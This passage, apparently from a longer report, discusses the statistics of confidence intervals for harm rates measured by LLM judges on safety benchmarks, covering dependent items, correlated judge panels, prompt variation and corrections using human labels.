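For families of ten with ρ no higher than 0.1, this is √(1.9 / 80) = 0.154, or 15.4 points. That is narrower than the 21.5 points from family sums because the evaluator has added information about the strength of the dependence. The advantage disappears when the limit on ρ is above about 0.3, or at higher confidence levels. At 99%, Chebyshev's inequality gives 34.5 points and family sums give 25.7.

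The coin example shows that the correlation alone can't support an interval much narrower than the one from Chebyshev's inequality. If the chance of copying rose slightly, from 5% to 5.1%, any interval with a half-width below 50 points would have less than 95% coverage. Chebyshev's inequality gives a half-width of 51 points.

Independence between families allows a narrower interval. Pelekis and colleagues prove an inequality that uses the variance as well as the range. It gives 12.1 points when applied to the means of 40 independent families of ten, with ρ no higher than 0.1.

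Chebyshev's inequality also works for overlapping groups. *Properties and Deviations of Random Sums of Densely Dependent Random Variables* (Sparkes and Zhang, 2023) shows that the variance depends on the correlations only through the average number of other scores that a score is correlated with and the average strength of those correlations. In the benchmark with 40 behaviours and ten templates, each score can be correlated with 48 others. If those correlations average at most 0.1, dependence multiplies the variance by at most 1 + 48 × 0.1 = 5.8. The half-width is then 26.9 points, compared with 42.9 from Janson's bound.

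Sparkes and Zhang also prove a Hoeffding-type inequality for samples in which every score depends on every other. It requires each score's error to have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. Scores of 0 and 1 don't meet this condition, since their errors take only two values and are asymmetric unless the harm rate is 50%.

An upper limit on ρ is hard to defend. Most measured correlations for related items are above 0.1, and an estimate from the benchmark's own scores is uncertain. If the evaluator is only 99% confident that ρ is at most 0.1, the remaining 1% counts toward the 5% permitted error. Chebyshev's inequality must then hold with 96% confidence, which increases the half-width from 15.4 to 17.2 points.

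The table lists the half-widths for 400 scores at 95% confidence. With an observed harm rate of 15%, an interval excludes a rate of zero only if its half-width is below 15 points.

| Assumption about the scores | Method | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | Hoeffding | 6.8 points |
| Produced in sequence, any dependence | Azuma–Hoeffding | 6.8 points, but for the average of the conditional means |
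| 40 independent families of ten, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size in Hoeffding's formula | 9.4 points, not guaranteed |
| Each score depends only on its neighbours in a sequence | Janson | 9.6 points |
| 40 independent families of ten, ρ at most 0.1 | Pelekis and colleagues | 12.1 points |
| 40 uncorrelated families of ten, ρ at most 0.1 | Chebyshev | 15.4 points |
| 40 independent families of ten, any dependence inside | Hoeffding on family sums | 21.5 points |
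| 40 behaviours crossed with ten templates, average correlation at most 0.1 | Chebyshev | 26.9 points |
| 20 families of two and ten of 36, any dependence inside | Hoeffding on family sums | 38.8 points |
| 40 behaviours crossed with ten templates, any dependence inside the groups | Janson | 42.9 points |
| Every score may depend on every other | Janson | 136 points (useless) |

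## Do more judges or varied judge prompts restore independence?

To avoid a wider interval for dependent scores, an evaluator could have several judges score each item or vary the judge's prompt. Extra judges don't narrow a Hoeffding interval because they add no items. Varied prompts can restore independence, but only if each item gets its own randomly drawn prompt.

### Nine verdicts on one item

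A panel of judges addresses only the correlation between judges on the same item, which limits how much a second opinion adds. It doesn't address the correlation between items scored by one judge, which limits how much we can learn from the benchmark mean.

If nine judges score each of 400 independent items and the evaluator averages their verdicts, each item has one score between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's formula still gives a half-width of 6.8 points. Setting n = 3,600 would give 2.3 points, but the formula requires independent observations, and the nine verdicts on an item all concern the same response. They are not independent even if the judges err independently of each other, since the benchmark still samples only 400 prompts and responses.

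A panel can reduce bias. We can split each judge's bias into a part that all plausible judges share and a part of its own. If the judges' own parts vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, their average over nine judges has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, but the shared part stays the same.

A majority vote can do better than an average. In the running example, 5% of responses are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones. Averaging nine such judges gives a flag rate of 14%, the same as for one. A majority vote flags 5.1% if the judges' errors are independent, because five of the nine will rarely be wrong about the same response, but it flags 14% if they all err on the same responses.

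### How often judges err together

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven model families. The main task, language inference, was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, with 100 human labels per item, and counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the most common label.

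On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Applying the effective sample size formula to judges instead of items gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes per item. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The extra votes are on the same items, so they don't increase a sample of 400 items to 880.

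Kohli also simulated nine independent voters with the real judges' error patterns. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, while the real majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the real majority fell 14 and 8 points short of the simulated one, and the best judge beat the panel. But an evaluator would need human labels to know which judge was best.

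Some items may be hard for everyone. The simulation accounted for this by using disagreement among people to measure difficulty, which explained only 7% of the gap on the main dataset. That probably understates the role of difficulty, because an item can be hard for language models without dividing people. Errors shared by most judges make the majority vote wrong whether or not difficulty causes them.

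Changing the prompt wording, label order or temperature left the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different model families.

None of Kohli's tasks involved scoring harm. The task closest to ordinary judging was choosing the better of two responses, where the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes and fell 7 points short of independent voting. The nearest evidence for safety judges is Schwinn and colleagues' finding that judges tended to fail on the same outputs.

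To see how a correlation of this size might affect a harm rate, suppose nine judges all misjudge the same 5% of harmful responses and the same 5% of harmless ones, and err independently on the rest often enough that each is wrong 10% of the time. The correlation between their errors is then 0.47, slightly more than the 0.44 that Kohli measured on the preference task. If 5% of responses are harmful, the majority flags 9.5%. Voting reduces the bias from 9 points for a single judge to 4.5, but adding more judges of the same kind would not reduce it further. A bias of 4.5 points is smaller than the Hoeffding half-width for 400 items but larger than the 3.0 points for 2,000.

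Language models in general often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing every judge with a stronger one could therefore make a panel more accurate but less diverse.

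*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Neither agreement rate applies directly to harm verdicts, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The relevant measure for those verdicts is whether judges err on the same items. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies such shared errors in fact-checking panels, where several judges can approve the same false claim.

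*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) addresses judges that occasionally return a wildly wrong score. For example, scoring software may record a zero when it can't read a judge's output, and on a harm scale that zero would count as "harmless". The method replaces the panel's average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. After the authors replaced 30% of the scores on one benchmark of response quality with random extremes, a three-judge panel had a root-mean-square error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average.

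For a single yes-or-no verdict and an odd number of judges, the geometric median is the majority vote. It protects against a minority of failing judges, but not against a bias that most of the panel shares.

Acharya and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, using correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the judges' raw scores. Raw scores are a poor basis for this because accurate judges agree whenever they both score a good response correctly. Their other measure, whether each judge's score is close to the reference score, is more useful. Its correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 imply that three judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

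### Asking the same judge again

Repeated ratings by one judge add even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten ratings from one judge were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The judges were seven open-weight models, run at a temperature of 0.7, and each judged whether an answer matched a reference answer. The study calculated correlations separately for correct and incorrect answers, so the agreement doesn't just reflect judges being right.

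More reruns would hardly have helped. For the least correlated judge under the main prompt, twenty ratings of one item would be equivalent to 1.89 independent ratings, and no number of ratings could be equivalent to more than 1.99. This limit is the earlier 1/ρ ceiling, applied to repeated ratings of a single item.

Reruns also can't measure how much the judge's prompt affects scores, because the prompt stays the same. A deterministic judge's reruns agree perfectly whether the prompt is lenient or strict. In a pilot reported in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and returned identical scores, giving a reliability of 1.000 that a bad judge would have matched. Zhu then showed in a simulation that varying the prompt's wording reveals its effect, even for a deterministic judge, but that three wordings are too few to estimate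 the effect well.

Lowering the temperature can make the prompt matter more. If a judge flags a borderline response 60% of the time under one prompt and 40% under another, those rates become 100% and 0% at temperature zero.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, had Qwen3.6-27B compare pairs of answers under 48 wordings of the prompt. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to 0.6%, but the variation due to the prompt rose almost fivefold. They measured that variation item by item, so some of it could cancel out in a benchmark mean. Still, an evaluator who only repeated identical calls would have concluded that the judge had become more reliable.

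### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which researchers have long used for language tests, splits the variance of scores into parts with different sources. Suppose an evaluator scores n items once under every combination of v judge prompts and m judge models. If the items, prompts and models are all random draws, the variance of the overall mean is

Var(X̄) = σ²(item)/n + σ²(prompt)/v + σ²(model)/m + σ²(item × prompt)/(nv) + σ²(item × model)/(nm) + σ²(prompt × model)/(vm) + σ²(rest)/(nvm).

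The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. For example, σ²(item × model) is large when judge models disagree about which items are harmful. Extra runs reduce only the part of the last term that comes from randomness between runs.

The terms for prompts, models and their interaction don't contain n. Together they form the variance floor created by drawing a judge configuration at random, and only more prompts or more models can lower it. An evaluator who wants to generalise only over prompts, and treats the chosen judge models as fixed, can drop the σ²(model)/m term.

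*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated ratings of 120 written requests, using four prompts, three models and five runs. Reruns with the same prompt and model agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the scores from a single run with one prompt and one model had a generalizability coefficient of only 0.74. This coefficient compares consistent differences between the requests with changes in their ranking across prompts, models and runs. Five runs with the same prompt and model raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

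Kishore wanted to rank individual responses, so differences between responses were the signal. For a harm rate, those differences are sampling noise, so the coefficient doesn't apply, although the variances still do. With Kishore's simulated variances, one configuration and 400 responses, prompts and models account for about 97% of the variance of the mean, so adding responses would barely reduce it.

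Messing applied this kind of analysis to real safety scores from three judges and 141 responses on the AILuminate benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the mean score, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 17%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

This seems to conflict with Zhang's 12 prompts, which moved one model's harm rate by 24 points. Part of the explanation may be that wording affected Messing's judges in different ways, an interaction that contributed a further 12%. All of Messing's wordings also kept the same rubric, and few of the responses were borderline. A pilot on the evaluator's own benchmark is therefore a better guide than either result. Three judges are very few for estimating a variance. In Kishore's example, the 95% interval for the variance between three models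 ran from 0.02 to 4.1.

Messing projected that using three prompts with three judges would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one prompt with one judge. Running five prompts eight times each with the same three judges would cost 120 times as much as one prompt with one judge and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

### A random prompt for each item

An evaluator can make the interval account for the choice of prompt, without extra judge calls, by listing acceptable judge prompts before scoring and drawing one at random for each item. Let Gᵢ be the prompt drawn for item i, and let Zᵢ again stand for everything else that varies, so the score is f(Zᵢ, Gᵢ). If the items are independent and the evaluator makes a separate draw for each one, the scores are independent too.

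Drawing a judge prompt independently for each item removes the covariance between scores that a single random prompt for the whole benchmark would create. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% confidence interval of ±6.8 points for 400 items. This interval is for the mean score over both items and prompts.

In the earlier example, half of the configurations have a judged harm rate of 10% and the other half 18%. If they differ only in their prompts and one randomly chosen prompt scores all 400 items, the standard deviation of the mean is 4.4 points. Drawing a prompt separately for each item reduces it to 1.7 points with the same 400 calls, because no single prompt's strictness can shift the whole result.

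The interval no longer describes any particular prompt, so it doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to report a harm rate under one published rubric. The prompts on the list must also use the same scale and definition of harm, or the average mixes different quantities. Choosing judge prompts at random doesn't remove the dependence within template families.

The evaluator can assign the prompts in rotation instead of drawing them at random. If the items are independent draws, the scores remain independent and Hoeffding's inequality still applies. Zhu and colleagues tested rotation with five judge models on MT-Bench. With five calls per question, it reduced the variance of the mean score by about 27% to 40% compared with choosing a judge at random for each call. A single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of resamples, and rotation lowered that rate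 to 20%.

Rotating judge prompts, or assigning them at random from a short list, supports conclusions about the average over the prompts on the list. If the evaluator has sampled 12 prompts from a much larger population and wants to generalise to that population, all the scores still depend on which 12 were sampled. Each item would then need its own prompt, drawn independently from the whole population.

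Using only one prompt per item makes it hard to measure how much the prompts differ. With 12 prompts and 400 items, each prompt is applied to only about 33 items. At a harm rate of 14%, the mean score for each prompt has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from sampling alone, which could easily hide a real difference of 4 points.

To see the spread, the evaluator can apply 12 sampled prompts to every item, which takes 4,800 calls. Each verdict shares its prompt with 399 others and its item with 11, so the evaluator averages the scores under each prompt and treats the 12 means as the data. For a fixed set of items, these means are independent, and Hoeffding's formula with n = 12 gives

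t = √(3.69 / 24) = 0.392,

or 39 percentage points. Janson's inequality gives the same half-width if the items are random as well, because at most 12 verdicts can all have different prompts and different items.

| Design for 400 independent items | Judge calls | Half-width | What the interval averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 400 | 6.8 points | Items, under that prompt |
| One prompt, ten runs per item | 4,000 | 6.8 points | Items, under that prompt |
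| Nine judges on every item | 3,600 | 6.8 points | Items, under that panel |
| A separate random prompt for each item | 400 | 6.8 points | Items and prompts |
| 12 random prompts, each on every item | 4,800 | 39 points | Items and prompts |

The last design collects the most data but has the widest interval, because it draws only 12 prompts. It is useful because it shows the 12 means side by side. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by giving each item its own random prompt for the main result, then applying all 12 prompts to a subset of perhaps 50 items to see how much scores vary between prompts. The main average should exclude the extra scores.

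Neither design removes a bias that all the prompts share. If every prompt overstated the harm rate by 9 points, the 12 means would agree closely, which could look reassuring.

Kishore built a shared bias into the simulated ratings by making all three models, but not the human raters, score longer responses higher. The average over four prompts and three models still passed the usual tests of agreement with people. Kishore could see the bias only after subtracting the human scores from the model scores and comparing the difference with response length.

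## Is Hoeffding's interval too wide, and can its slack absorb dependence?

For independent scores, Hoeffding's interval is wider than it needs to be. With 400 yes-or-no verdicts, it is about 1.4 times as wide as an exact interval if the judge flags half of the responses, and about three times as wide if it flags 5%. At low harm rates, this extra width can cover a good deal of dependence between items, but it doesn't guarantee the stated coverage, and it doesn't correct judge bias.

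### Where the extra width comes from

Hoeffding's formula uses only the range of the scores, so it has to allow for the largest possible variance, 1/4. If the judge flags 5% of responses, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, about a fifth as large.

The rest of the slack comes from the exponential bound in the proof, which overstates the chance of a large error. Even when the variance is 1/4, a 95% interval based on the normal distribution has a half-width of 0.98/√n, compared with 1.36/√n for Hoeffding's.

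Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a sharper bound, of which the familiar formula is a simplification. For any value x below the expected mean μ,

P(X̄ ≤ x) ≤ exp(−n K(x, μ)), where K(x, μ) = x ln(x/μ) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − μ)).

A matching bound holds above μ. The sharper bound needs the same assumptions as the simple formula, but its limits have to be found numerically. For 20 flags in 400 responses, it gives a 95% interval from 2.6% to 8.5%, while the simple formula gives 0% to 11.8%.

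### Intervals for yes-or-no verdicts

If the verdicts are independent and each has the same probability p of being a flag, the number of flags has a binomial distribution. Items drawn independently from one population meet this condition. The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated from that distribution. With k flags, its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer flags has probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the value at which k or more flags has probability δ/2. Its coverage is at least 95% at every n, and usually a little more because the number of flags is a whole number.

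The Wilson interval contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed proportion p̂, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. With z = 1.96, its limits are

( p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / (1 + z²/n).

It relies on the normal approximation, so its coverage at finite n is close to 95% but not guaranteed.

The table compares these intervals for 400 independent verdicts. It also includes the empirical Bernstein interval, which is meant mainly for graded scores.

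| Flags in 400 | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–6.8% | 0–2.6% | 0–0.9% | 0–1.0% |
| 20 (5%) | 0–11.8% | 0–10.8% | 3.1–7.6% | 3.3–7.6% |
| 60 (15%) | 8.2–21.8% | 7.1–22.9% | 11.6–18.9% | 11.8–18.8% |
| 200 (50%) | 43.2–56.8% | 40.0–60.0% | 45.0–55.0% | 45.1–54.9% |

The difference matters most when harm is rare. Suppose a judge finds no harmful responses among 520 independent items, and the developer wants a one-sided 95% upper bound on the judged harm rate. Hoeffding's simple formula gives √(ln 20 / 1,040), or 5.4%. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the rate p at which 520 harmless verdicts would have probability 5%, so (1 − p)^520 = 0.05 and p is 0.57%. With the simple formula, the developer would need about 45,000 items without a flag to reach the same bound. Hoeffding's sharper form also gives 0.57%, so the gap comes entirely from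 using the simple formula.

Wilson's one-sided bound is 0.52%, which is slightly too low. If the judged harm rate were 0.55%, the benchmark would produce no flags 5.7% of the time, and the bound would then be below that rate.

### Intervals for graded scores

Clopper–Pearson and Wilson don't apply to grades from 1 to 5, even after an evaluator rescales them to run from 0 to 1. An empirical Bernstein interval does, and it uses the sample variance v as well as the range. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the upper limit as

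X̄ + √( 2v ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

For a two-sided interval, an evaluator uses δ/2 at each end. The guarantee holds at every n for independent scores from one distribution. The second term shrinks as the scores become more alike. The third accounts for estimating the variance. If 2,000 rescaled scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the half-width is 1.2 points, compared with 3.0 for Hoeffding.

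The third term can also make the interval wider than Hoeffding's, as it does in the last two rows of the table. Kotte worked out exactly when this happens. With L = ln(2/δ), the empirical Bernstein limit is the wider one if v exceeds

(n / (2L)) × ( √(L/(2n)) − 7L/(3(n − 1)) )².

This threshold approaches 1/4 as n grows. At δ = 0.1 and fewer than 35 scores, the expression in the outer brackets isn't positive, so the empirical Bernstein interval is wider than Hoeffding's whatever the data.

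Kotte then found that, at δ = 0.1, Hoeffding can never show that an error rate is below a target when empirical Bernstein cannot, if the target is below 16.9%. This threshold is lowest at 88 scores and rises towards 50% for large samples. These figures favour empirical Bernstein because Kotte uses ln(2/δ) in both limits, although a one-sided Hoeffding bound needs only ln(1/δ). With 400 yes-or-no verdicts, a two-sided 95% empirical Bernstein interval is narrower than Hoeffding's only if the observed rate is below about 9%.

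The same pattern appeared in Kotte's tests on question answering, classification and data extraction, which were scored against known answers, not by a judge. Kotte checked whether each bound could certify that the error rate among a model's more confident answers was below a target. At targets of 20% or less, Hoeffding certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence measure and target, empirical Bernstein certified 72, and a betting method certified 80. At a target of 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations, empirical Bernstein certified 35, and the betting method certified 41.

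Betting intervals test each candidate value m for the expected score by imagining a gambler who bets against it. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, describe the procedure:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each score Xᵢ, the gambler chooses a stake ℓᵢ using only the earlier scores.

2. The score multiplies the wealth by 1 + ℓᵢ(Xᵢ − m). The stake must be small enough that the wealth can't become negative.

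3. If m is the true expected score, the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Markov's inequality, the wealth then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

4. The interval contains every m for which the final wealth is below 1/δ.

The guarantee holds at every n for independent scores between 0 and 1 from one distribution, whatever the stakes. Better stakes make the interval narrower. With 520 scores of zero, a gambler who always bet the maximum on low scores would multiply their wealth by 1/(1 − m) each time and rule out every m above 0.57%, as Clopper–Pearson does. A single score of 1 would bankrupt that gambler, so practical methods use smaller stakes.

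Hoeffding's inequality is equivalent to a betting strategy with a fixed stake. Voráček and Orabona point out that a gambler who bets this way can reach the target wealth and then lose it by continuing to bet. They recalculate the stake from the number of scores left and the wealth still needed, and prove that the resulting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's. An evaluator with graded scores can therefore narrow the interval without losing the guarantee, as long as the scores are independent.

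### Normal intervals in small evaluations

Most published error bars come from the normal approximation, which tends to make them too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates. At 100 questions, the approximation's 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller evaluations. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for independent yes-or-no results and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice.

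The 92.5% is an average over success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it understates the problem for rare harms. If a judge flags 0.5% of responses, a 400-item benchmark has no flags about 13% of the time. The normal interval has zero width in those cases, and its overall coverage at this flag rate is only about 86%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions, such as several questions about one text. In small samples, neither the ordinary normal interval nor the one with clustered standard errors had the right coverage. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which ignore the clusters, also had the wrong coverage. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every sample size.

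The test was demanding because its settings imply a typical correlation of about 0.6 within clusters, higher than most of the correlations measured on real benchmarks. The successful Bayesian method also assumed the same kind of model that generated the data. Still, the results show that replacing Hoeffding's interval with a narrower one doesn't account for dependence, and can make the problem worse by removing the slack.

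### How much dependence the slack can hide

The best practical defence of Hoeffding's interval is that this slack lets it tolerate moderate dependence. If the 520 unflagged items came from 52 independent families of ten identical verdicts, the correct exact bound would be 5.6%, based on 52 verdicts. The Clopper–Pearson bound for 520 independent items, 0.57%, would be about ten times too low, while Hoeffding's 5.4% would be almost right.

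The normal approximation shows how far this goes. With a design effect of D, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance, the standard deviation of the mean is √(Dp(1 − p)/n). A Hoeffding interval keeps about 95% coverage if 1.96 of these standard deviations fit inside its half-width. The sample size cancels out, leaving

D ≤ ln(40) / (2 × 1.96² × p(1 − p)) ≈ 0.48 / (p(1 − p)).

| Judged harm rate | Design effect tolerated | Largest correlation, families of ten | Largest correlation, families of 25 |
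|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.1 | any | 0.38 |
| 14% | 4.0 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

At a judged harm rate of 5%, Hoeffding's interval for 400 items would still have 95% coverage if the items carried only as much information as 40 independent ones. Many safety benchmarks have rates this low, so the argument that the interval's slack absorbs dependence can't be dismissed. At a rate of 14%, coverage would stay above 95% if items came in families of ten with the 0.28 correlation seen on MGSM, but not with the 0.54 seen on DROP.

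On ClawsBench, the office-task benchmark, the dependence between trials is slightly more than Hoeffding's slack can absorb. Five trials per task with a correlation of 0.48 give a design effect of 2.9, but at Claude Opus 4.6's 23% rate of unsafe actions, the slack covers a design effect of only 2.7. This is consistent with the earlier comparison, in which resampling whole tasks gave a wider interval than Hoeffding's formula.

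Adding items to the same templates can also use up the slack, because it raises the actual design effect while the tolerated one doesn't depend on n. Suppose an evaluator expands 40 templates from ten items each to 250, with a judged harm rate of 14% and a within-template correlation of 0.1. The design effect rises from 1.9 to 25.9. Hoeffding's half-width falls to 1.4 points, but nominal coverage would require about 3.5, so actual coverage falls to about 56%.

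### Why the slack is not a guarantee

The calculation assumes that errors in the mean are roughly normally distributed. Rare failures shared by the whole benchmark break this assumption, as in the earlier example of copied coin tosses. Suppose the judge's provider sends 8% of runs to a stricter version of the judge, which flags 15% of responses instead of the usual 4.1%, so the average flag rate across runs is 5%. With 400 items, the design effect of 8.3 is within the calculated tolerance even for a 99% interval, but that interval misses the 5% average about 7% of the time.

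One part of the defence holds under any dependence, but only because the interval is uninformative. With 400 items, Hoeffding's one-sided upper bound is the observed rate plus 6.1 points, so it can never be below 6.1%. If the judged harm rate is 5%, the bound is always above it, even if all 400 verdicts are copies of one. For the same reason, no result on 400 items could show with this bound that the rate is below 5%.

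If the maximum allowed harm rate is above 6.1%, dependence can cause false passes. Suppose a developer must show that the judged harm rate is below 10%, and the rate is exactly 10%. If the benchmark consists of 40 independent families of ten identical verdicts, the model passes 8% of the time, which exceeds the intended limit of 5%.

To rely on the slack, an evaluator also has to know that the design effect is small enough. An evaluator who knows this could use the information directly, for example in a clustered standard error or in one of the guaranteed bounds for dependent scores.

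The slack doesn't help with judge bias, because it only affects how often the interval contains the judged rate. In the running example, the 9-point bias exceeds the half-width of a normal interval once there are about 57 items, and that of Hoeffding's interval once there are 228. This difference is no reason to prefer Hoeffding's interval, because the evaluator can't tell from the scores how large the bias is.

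### What evaluators report in practice

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives most harmless response rates with a margin. On single harmful requests, the rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%) without a system prompt and 99.53% (± 0.08%) on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The tables don't define the margin, but it appears to come from a normal approximation. If ± 0.08% is a 95% half-width, a normal interval would need about 28,000 independent responses and Hoeffding's about 2.9 million. One child-safety result, 99.90% (± 0.15%), extends past 100%, which a Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval never does. Most results of exactly 0% or 100% have no margin, but Hoeffding's formula would always give one.

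The same card has a clear example of template families. A new test of influence operations, such as running networks of fake personas, uses 16 scenarios, each producing ten conversations. Hoeffding's half-width would be 10.7 points if all 160 conversations were independent. It would be 34 points for a claim about new scenarios that allows any dependence among conversations from the same scenario.

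Anthropic also describes its grading of the single harmful requests as "deliberately conservative", so that reviewers can see more kinds of failure. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. Conservative grading is reasonable for finding problems, but if a reader's standard for harm is more lenient, the margin doesn't cover the difference.

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers several intervals. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, its general interval function uses Student's t-distribution by default, which adjusts the normal method for an estimated variance. For yes-or-no scores, the documentation recommends a Wilson interval instead. Both functions accept a cluster label, such as the template that produced each item. Given a label, the Wilson function replaces n with an effective sample size calculated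 from the clustered standard error. This approximation is sensible, but it fails when a benchmark has no flags, because the ordinary and clustered standard errors are both zero and their ratio is undefined.

Inspect also averages repeated runs of an item into one score by default before it calculates most metrics, so an evaluator is less likely to count them as independent observations. But clustering is optional, and UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* asks for at least a mean or accuracy and a standard error, nothing more. An evaluator who reports only that minimum on a benchmark with template families would report a standard error that is too small.

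NIST favours explicit statistical models. Keller and colleagues propose generalized linear mixed models, which can give each question its own random difficulty and separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers. An evaluator could also add a random effect for each template. The resulting intervals can be much narrower than Hoeffding's, but their coverage depends on how well the model describes the scores. NIST also has a separate set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which was still a public draft when Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* appeared in March 2026.

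None of these approaches puts a Hoeffding interval around judge scores, but *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* uses Hoeffding's inequality for coding tasks when each task has been run only once. When some tasks have a second run, it switches to an interval that narrows if the repeated runs agree. With the same budget of 1,100 outputs, that method gave narrower intervals than ordinary random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. Its guarantee holds even if the outcomes of the planned runs depend on each other, because the evaluator chooses at random which of those runs to carry out. But the interval covers only the average over the planned runs, not the rate on new prompts.

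## Can human labels turn the interval into one for the true harm rate?

Human labels can give a valid interval for the true harm rate if people label a random sample of the benchmark's items. But Hoeffding's inequality gives a narrower interval from those labels alone than from the labels combined with judge scores. Methods that use the variance of the judge's errors can do better, mainly when harm is common or the judge rarely raises false alarms.

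An evaluator can correct the judge's average using the judge's error rates, add to it the average difference between human and judge scores, or widen the interval by an assumed limit on the bias. Unless stated otherwise, the examples use 10,000 items scored only by the judge and a separate calibration set of 400 items with both judge scores and human labels. All the items are independent draws from one population.

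### Correcting for the judge's error rates

In the running example, the judge flags a share s = 90% of harmful responses and a share f = 10% of harmless ones, which turns a true harm rate of 5% into a judged rate of 14%. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. It solves the formula for the judged rate backwards:

true harm rate = (judged harm rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05.

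If the evaluator knows s and f exactly, Hoeffding's guarantee also applies to the true harm rate. The correction shifts the interval and divides its half-width by s − f. With 400 judge scores, the half-width grows from 6.8 to 8.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from 0% to 13.5%. A judge that flags 60% of harmful responses and 30% of harmless ones would widen the half-width to 22.6 points.

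In practice the evaluator has to estimate both rates, and at low harm rates the result depends heavily on f. If f is actually 10%, estimating it at 12% lowers the corrected harm rate from 5% to 2.6%, and estimating it at 8% raises the corrected rate to 7.3%. An error of 10 percentage points in s moves the corrected rate only to 4.4% or 5.7%.

Lee and colleagues account for this uncertainty with a normal approximation. Let p be the judged rate, θ the true rate and n the number of items with only a judge score. If the calibration set contains m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses, the variance of the corrected rate is about

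[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)².

Their interval also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which improves coverage in small samples. They simulated a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%, using 1,000 judged items and 200 labels. Coverage stayed close to 95% at all 21 true rates they tried, while an interval around the raw judge score almost always missed the true rate.

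We can use the same variance formula to check when the judge is worth using. In the running example, with 380 harmless and 20 harmful responses in the calibration set, the interval for the corrected rate has a half-width of 3.8 points, compared with 2.1 points for a normal interval from the 400 human labels alone. Running the judge on more items would hardly narrow the corrected interval, because most of its uncertainty comes from estimating f.

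Under Lee and colleagues' condition, if a judge is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses, the correction beats the human labels alone only when the true harm rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a harm rate of 5%, the judge would have to be right about 96% of the time on both. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

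The correction does worse than the labels alone partly because it uses the 400 labelled responses only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the number that were harmful. This discards useful information when the calibration set is a random sample of the benchmark, but it is an advantage when the set comes from another source with a different harm rate.

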